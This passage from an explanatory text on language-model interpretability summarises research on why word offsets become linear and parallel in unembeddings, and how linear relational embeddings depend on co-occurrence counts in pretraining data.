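A language model predicts a word from the whole preceding text, so the final hidden state takes the place of the neighbour vector c. Its dot product with u(queen) − u(king) is again the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities after the text. By the same argument as for word2vec, the king-to-queen and man-to-woman offsets in the unembedding table would be equal if the queen-to-king probability ratio matched the woman-to-man ratio after every text. But the ratios differ after a text about beekeeping, which makes "queen" more likely than "king" without making "woman" more likely than "man".

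In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask how the offsets can become parallel anyway. In their model, a text fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Each token stands for one complete combination of concepts, and the combinations for "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

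The gender offsets are provably parallel if the odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. This result is much like the ones for word2vec. It covers only the part of each offset that such texts can reveal. The condition holds when all the concepts are independent, which is a strong assumption about a language.

Their second argument uses texts that do fix the gender. After such a text the wrong word has a probability of zero, which the formula for next-token probabilities can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart. Let f₁ be the final hidden state after a text that requires a female word and f₀ the one after a text that requires a male word. For a word pair with offset Δ, Jiang and colleagues study the error

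exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error. These changes can only add multiples of f₁ to Δ and subtract multiples of f₀. This is true for every word pair, so all the offsets grow in the same direction.

The simplest case has an exact solution. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1), and let the steps be very small. An offset that starts at (a, b) has then moved, after training time t, to

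(log(t + exp(a)), −log(t + exp(−b)))

Suppose the king-to-queen offset starts at (0.3, 0.5) and the man-to-woman offset at (−0.4, 0.2), so they are almost perpendicular. At t = 100, they are almost identical, at (4.62, −4.61) and (4.61, −4.61).

Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two such offsets approaches 1 when the hidden states stay fixed during training. With suitable starting values, this also holds when the hidden states change, and the difference f₁ − f₀ then comes to point in the same direction as the offsets. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, the average cosine between token offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1. The offsets stayed reasonably parallel when they left out some words or texts, used fewer dimensions or switched to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

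They also looked for the predicted match between hidden states and tokens in Llama 2 7B. They took the average difference between the final hidden states for the same sentences in French and Spanish. This average aligned better with the French-to-Spanish token offset than with the offsets of unrelated concepts, although the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations.

One reason for the gap may be slow convergence. In the example, the offsets grow only with the logarithm of training time. If the vectors had more than two entries, any part of Δ perpendicular to both f₁ and f₀ would stay unchanged and become small only relative to the rest of Δ. Real texts also rarely rule a word out. If a male word still has a 1% chance after a supposedly female text, the best value of Δ · f₁ is about 4.6, and Δ stops growing once Δ · f₁ reaches that value.

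Jiang and colleagues' model has no layers or attention. It only looks up one vector for each text and one for each token. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs therefore cover only the last layer of a real model. They give a reason for parallel gender offsets in Llama 2's unembedding table, but not for the capitals that word arithmetic finds in its middle layers. Jiang and colleagues also study only one part of the error that a language model minimises, and the other parts may pull the offsets in different directions.

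### How often the two words occur together

None of these theories predicts how much text a model needs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for LREs, the matrices plus constants that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They used 24 factual relations and three models, GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, separately for eight points in training.

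Each LRE was judged by how often edits based on it changed the model's answer as intended. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. It correlated less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred overall.

Success rates averaged above 90% once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Relations above the threshold already had good LREs early in training, after 41 billion tokens. Larger models seem to need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

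A model can recall facts without having a good LRE for the relation. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but edits with the LRE worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training text only about 21 times on average. By contrast, at one point in training, edits worked 65% of the time for foods and their countries, while the model got only 42% of the answers right.

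The link is strong enough that a model's LREs can help estimate how often words occurred in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo's LREs and applied it to GPT-J. For the objects, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the regression used only the probabilities the model gave to the right answers. The LREs helped less in estimating how often a subject and object occurred together, where the figures were 76% and 66%.

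Merullo and colleagues didn't change any training data, so their study can't show whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure. Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. Countries and their largest cities are common in text, but they are also unambiguous and appear in many other contexts. Companies and their chief executives are rarer, and the answers are personal names, which Hernandez and colleagues suspected were hard to encode linearly for reasons other than frequency. Following the same relation through training doesn't remove the problem, because the model also improves in other ways as the co-occurrence counts rise.

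The experiments on word vectors give some reason to doubt that co-occurrence is the direct cause. Analogies survived in those experiments when researchers removed the pairs themselves, because the rest of the vocabulary held the same information. Subjects and objects that occur together 1,000 times also occur in a lot of other text, and that text may produce the linear structure. But a model can hardly learn who runs a company from texts that never mention the two together, so facts may depend on direct co-occurrence more than gender or plurals do. One could test this by training two copies of a small model, one without the sentences that mention both a country and its capital, and comparing their LREs.
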